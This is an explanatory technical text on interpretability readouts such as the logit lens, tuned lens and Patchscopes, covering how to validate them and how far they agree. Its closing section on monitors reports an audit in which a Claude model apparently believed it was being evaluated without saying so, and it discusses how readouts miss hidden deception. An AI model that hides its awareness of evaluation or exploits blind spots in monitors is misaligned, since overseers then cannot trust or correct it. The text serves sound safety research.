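The large vector stays in place until the last few layers, where the model erases it and writes its prediction for that position. The vector acts through attention and never becomes a word, so no translator could find the right word for it. A different direction that is dark at layer 3 could in principle hold content that later layers turn into words, and missing that content would be a drift error.

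Cancedda expected the dark directions to carry information about the text over long distances without affecting the next-word prediction. He found that they were mainly involved in attention sinks. Dark directions can therefore be essential to a model without carrying hidden information about the text.

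## How to check a readout before believing it

If a readout of layer 20 ranks "Mars" first on the planet prompt, the hidden state may encode Mars, the translator may have supplied it, or the readout may return "Mars" on any text about space. Several checks help tell these cases apart, but none detects every error.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A second readout with different assumptions | An error peculiar to one method | Errors that both methods share |
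| Prompts with a known intermediate concept | A readout that regularly misses such concepts | How often its other words are wrong |
| A probe trained on the full state (a rough ceiling) | The idea that a missing word means missing information | Whether the model uses the information |
| A readout that ignores its input (a floor) | Words that would appear on any text | Whether the words reflect more than the current token |
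| An intervention on the direction read | A word whose direction has no effect on the output | Whether the effect comes from damage, or from a direction the model does not normally use |

The easiest check is to find the readout's floor, either by giving the translator a state from an unrelated text or by listing the tokens that the model outputs most often on average. If "Mars" ranks as high there as it did for the prompt, its rank is no evidence about the prompt. This comparison would expose the logit lens's preference for common words, which accounted for much of its early success at ranking GPT-2's next token. A stricter floor comes from applying the readout to the token vector that enters the first layer, which depends on the text but has not passed through any layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, build a related correction into the J++-lens by filtering spurious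 tokens out of its lists, though a filter can also hide a token on the rare text where it belongs.

A probe gives a ceiling because everything a readout returns is a function of the hidden state. If X is some property of the text, the readout cannot contain more information about X than the state does:

I(X; readout(h)) ≤ I(X; h)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The ceiling is only rough because a linear probe can miss information that the state holds in a more complicated form. The inequality also covers only information about the text, so it doesn't limit the knowledge about the world that a readout can add, such as the order of the planets.

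One test of a readout is whether it shows the intermediate concept a prompt is expected to require. The Jacobian lens did best on this test, but the test is reliable only if the researcher is right about how the model reaches its answer. For example, a researcher might expect a model to get from "fourth planet" to "red" by way of "Mars". If the model links "fourth planet" directly to "red", a readout without "Mars" is correct, but the test counts it as a miss.

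### Patchscopes

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all apply at most one linear or affine map to the state and then score the result with W_U. A second readout is more informative if it works differently. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, copy the hidden state into another prompt and let the model continue from there:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the state h at layer l and the position of interest.
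2. If necessary, transform the state with a map f, for example because the receiving model has hidden states of a different width.
3. Run the receiving model on a second prompt up to layer l*. This prompt might repeat a few words and end with a placeholder, as in "river → river; seven → seven; ?".
4. Replace the state at the placeholder with f(h), run the remaining layers and read the text that the model produces.

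The logit lens is the special case where the state is sent unchanged to the last layer of the same model. The tuned lens also sends it there, but applies an affine map first. No layers remain after that point, so the receiving prompt makes no difference in either case.

If the state enters the second run at the same layer it came from, in the same model (l* = l), it already fits that layer's coordinates. The later layers can then process it without a translator, which avoids most of the problem of basis drift. The output can also be several words long, so a concept doesn't need its own token.

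Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well a repetition prompt recovers the model's next-token prediction in LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. From layer 10 upward, the prompt did better than both the logit lens and a trained translator in all four models. They call the translator a tuned lens, but they fitted it by least squares, as Yom Din and colleagues did. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a translator trained with the KL loss would have done.

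Patchscopes also produce readable text from early layers. When researchers read the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, they got descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. They interpret this as the model gradually identifying who the name refers to. But an early state could also produce "Great Britain" if it holds little more than "Great" and the receiving run completes it with a common phrase.

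### What the receiving run can add

If a state holds only France, copying it into "The capital of X is" in place of X may still produce "Paris", because the remaining layers look up the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information. They claim only that the information can be recovered from the state with the help of the later layers.

Moving a hidden state to a new prompt guarantees that nothing else from the original prompt can reach the output. If the original prompt mentions France and the new one does not, a correct "France" is good evidence that the state carried it. "Paris" is weaker evidence, because the model can supply it from memory.

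Another of their experiments shows that this addition can be large. They gave a model two-step factual questions, choosing ones where it could do each step separately but often failed to combine them. Ordinary generation answered 20% correctly, written reasoning 36%, and a Patchscope 50%. Patching is therefore useful for correcting mistakes, but the patched run often finds an answer that the ordinary run did not. Someone using it as a readout could wrongly conclude that the model had already worked out the answer.

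The receiving prompt also restricts the model's output. "The capital of X is" makes a city the likely answer even if the state at X came from the word "bicycle". Running the same prompt with states from unrelated texts would show which answers come from the prompt alone. A stronger receiving model, such as Vicuna 13B given states from Vicuna 7B, can produce better descriptions, but it can also add more information from its own training that isn't in the states.

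In their course notes *Lenses*, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out that when a Patchscope gives an uninterpretable result, the problem could be the original model, the receiving model or the prompt. They suggest trying several receiving models. Comparing the results can expose one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text may share a quirk, such as turning "Great" into "Great Britain".

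### How often readouts agree

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens to estimate when a model settles on its answer while writing out its reasoning. They counted the model as committed at the end of a step if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 30%. Across nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems, this measure matched whether the text had already stated the answer on only 61.9% of steps. Most of the mismatches they classified were steps where the lens's probability for the answer hardly changed while the model kept writing.

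These conclusions depend on the lens, so the researchers compared it with two other readouts.

| Compared with the logit lens | Agreement | Only the logit lens found the answer | Only the other readout found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, middle layers | 75.6% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Patchscopes, final layer | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Tuned lens, four pairs of model and task | 99.2% to 100% | At most 0.8% | At most 0.8% |

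Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, because when it finds an answer, Patchscopes almost always finds the same one. But Patchscopes would also agree every time if it returned the correct answer at every step, whatever the hidden state contained. Judging this result requires knowing how often Patchscopes returns the correct answer overall, and how often it still returns that answer when given a hidden state from a different question.

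Basis drift cannot explain disagreements between the logit lens and Patchscopes at the final layer, because the logit lens there gives the model's actual next-token prediction. At the end of a reasoning step, the next token is often a word such as "Therefore", even if the model already has the answer. Patchscopes might recover an answer held for later, or the run that receives the hidden state might compute the answer itself. The two readouts can therefore disagree even when each is right about what it measures.

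One example works as a known-concept test. Qwen2.5-14B derived the minimum of an expression and wrote that it was 16, but at the end of that step the logit lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability rose to 1.00 only when the next step stated 16 as the answer. Li and colleagues accept that on mathematical derivations the lens may track whether the model has committed to an answer token rather than whether it knows the solution.

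### Why agreement on a yes/no question is a weak test

The tuned lens comparison checks only whether each readout gives the correct answer enough probability. If neither does, they count as agreeing, even if one lens ranks "Mars" first and the other ranks a punctuation mark first.

High agreement can also come from one outcome being much more common than the other. If two lenses find the answer on shares a and b of the steps, independently of each other, their expected agreement is

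ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two readouts each find the answer on 1% of steps, they will agree on 98% of steps by chance. If each finds it on half the steps, chance agreement is 50%. So 99.2% agreement is impressive in the second case but not in the first.

Li and colleagues take the agreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens as evidence that the logit lens's assumption of linearity does not bias their results. But the tuned lens relies on the same assumption, so both lenses could miss the same nonlinear content. Li and colleagues also fitted the tuned lens's translators on only 30 examples. If training started from the identity, as Belrose and colleagues' did, 30 examples may have been too few to move the translators far from the logit lens, which would also explain the agreement.

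Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out the geometry of a question with two possible answers. If z is the normalised state and u_yes and u_no are the rows of W_U for the two answers, then

log p(yes) − log p(no) = z·(u_yes − u_no)

Comparing "yes" with "no" uses only one direction out of perhaps 4,096. Suppose two lenses both give "yes" a logit of 3 and "no" a logit of 1, but the first gives "Mars" a logit of 9 and the second gives it −2. Both lenses give "yes" 88% of the probability shared between "yes" and "no". Over the whole vocabulary, though, the first lens puts almost all its probability on "Mars", while the second still ranks "yes" first.

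A comparison of models by Chlenski and colleagues suggests a better way to measure agreement between lenses. On a set of yes/no questions, the log-odds of Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o had an r² of 0.66, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Among questions with the same correct answer, r² fell to 0.42 for one answer and 0.35 for the other, so much of the overall agreement came from both models separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. Comparing two lenses separately for each correct answer would show whether they also agree on finer differences.

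The researchers also removed one sentence at a time from the prompts. The median r² between models was 0.72 for their predictions but only 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different parts of the text. The same test could be used to compare two lenses. If they decode the same content, removing a sentence should change both readouts in similar ways.

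If the logit lens and the tuned lens agree in late layers, they may still disagree in early ones, because the tuned lens's translator has less to correct as the hidden states approach the coordinates that the unembedding matrix W_U reads. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, they converge in the last few layers, but their top words almost never match in the first third.

### Errors that come from a shared unembedding

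Two lenses can also agree on a wrong word because they use the same W_U and final normalisation. If a concept has no token of its own but lies close to the W_U row for "photo", correcting the coordinates may raise the probability that both lenses assign to "photo". In GPT-2, the constant vector in the final normalisation raises the scores of common words under both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. Agreement between these lenses is therefore weak evidence against a vocabulary error.

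Some newer methods translate a hidden state into ordinary text instead of scoring single tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a language model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt state and the original. On three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative over training, but the training does not directly reward faithfulness. For instance, the two copies could learn to use a phrase that helps rebuild the state but misleads a human reader.

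Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a language model to write example texts instead of explanations. Given a direction, the trained model writes a text meant to produce a hidden state pointing the same way. Anyone can run that text through the original model and measure the cosine between the resulting state and the direction, without trusting the model that wrote the text. On Qwen3.6-27B, the generated texts activated 89% of the sparse-autoencoder features held out for testing.

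A high cosine confirms that the text produces a similar state, but not which property of the text is responsible. A passage about Mars has a topic, a style and a current word, and any of these could account for the match. Changing one property at a time and measuring the cosine again would narrow down the cause.

### How much information a readout keeps

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, used probes to compare the information in a tuned lens's scores with the information in the full state. They showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word answer about whether a particular object was present. In one set of 2,400 artificial scenes, each scene contained three to ten objects of known shape, colour, size and material. The researchers tested whether the probes could recover these properties, including ones the question had not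 mentioned.

With the full hidden state at the best layer, the probes were almost perfect on every property except the object's position. The researchers then gave the probes only the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer. These scores still retained much of the information about the scene, although a 32-layer model yields only 64 of them, compared with several thousand numbers in a single hidden state.

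A reader who sees only "yes" at the top of each layer's list cannot tell whether the object is metal or rubber, though the exact scores may reveal it. A word's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the readout, and even weaker evidence that it is missing from the state. The scores for "yes" and "no" also contain information about things those words do not name, so a check for leaks of private information should cover the scores as well as the words.

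The final layer's two scores mainly contained information that could change the answer, such as the amount of noise in the image. When the probes could use more of the final scores, they recovered more about the object in question, roughly as much as from an equal number of tuned-lens scores. They generally recovered more about the other objects from the tuned-lens scores than from the final scores.

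### Interventions and their own controls

Changing the direction behind a word tests whether the model depends on it, and causal basis extraction does this for directions that have no name. Interventions need controls too, as an experiment by Li and colleagues illustrates. They took the direction u of the answer token's row in W_U, scaled to length one, and changed the state to

h_new = h − α(u·h)u

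Setting α to 1 removes the component, while setting it to 10 reverses its direction and makes it nine times as large. The experiments used strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10, and the reported results are for whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. The strongest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on planning problems, where 11 of 20 answers switched between right and wrong. On a set of hard science questions, at most 10% switched at any layer.

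At strengths of 5 and 10, some of the model's text collapsed into repeated fragments such as "ump", so an answer may have become wrong because the intervention damaged the model's ability to write. The direction also comes from W_U, so reducing it in late layers directly makes the answer token less likely. The experiment shows that the model needs this direction to write the answer, but is weaker evidence that the model had already determined the answer when the lens showed it. The result would be easier to interpret if the strength were fixed in advance and a random direction were changed by the same amount for comparison.

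Li and colleagues also ran a test that edited the model's written text rather than its hidden states. In 1,733 cases, they took a step that the model wrote after the lens showed a stable answer and replaced it with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. The differences are small, but they suggest that the steps chosen using the lens mattered less to the final answer.

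### Using readouts in monitors

Anthropic's interpretability team increasingly works on tools for monitoring models, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss more of what leads to a decision.

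Translating hidden states into text could help fill this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so. They supported these findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Lindsey writes that concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect a model's internal activations directly.

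A readout used as a monitor has to process far more text than researchers can check by intervention, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a hidden intention to deceive, and the readout flags 90% of those conversations and 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. Researchers could examine the flagged conversations with a second readout or an intervention, but they would still miss the 10 deceptive conversations that were not flagged. To estimate how many the readout misses, they would have to test it on models with known hidden behaviours or check a random sample of unflagged conversations.
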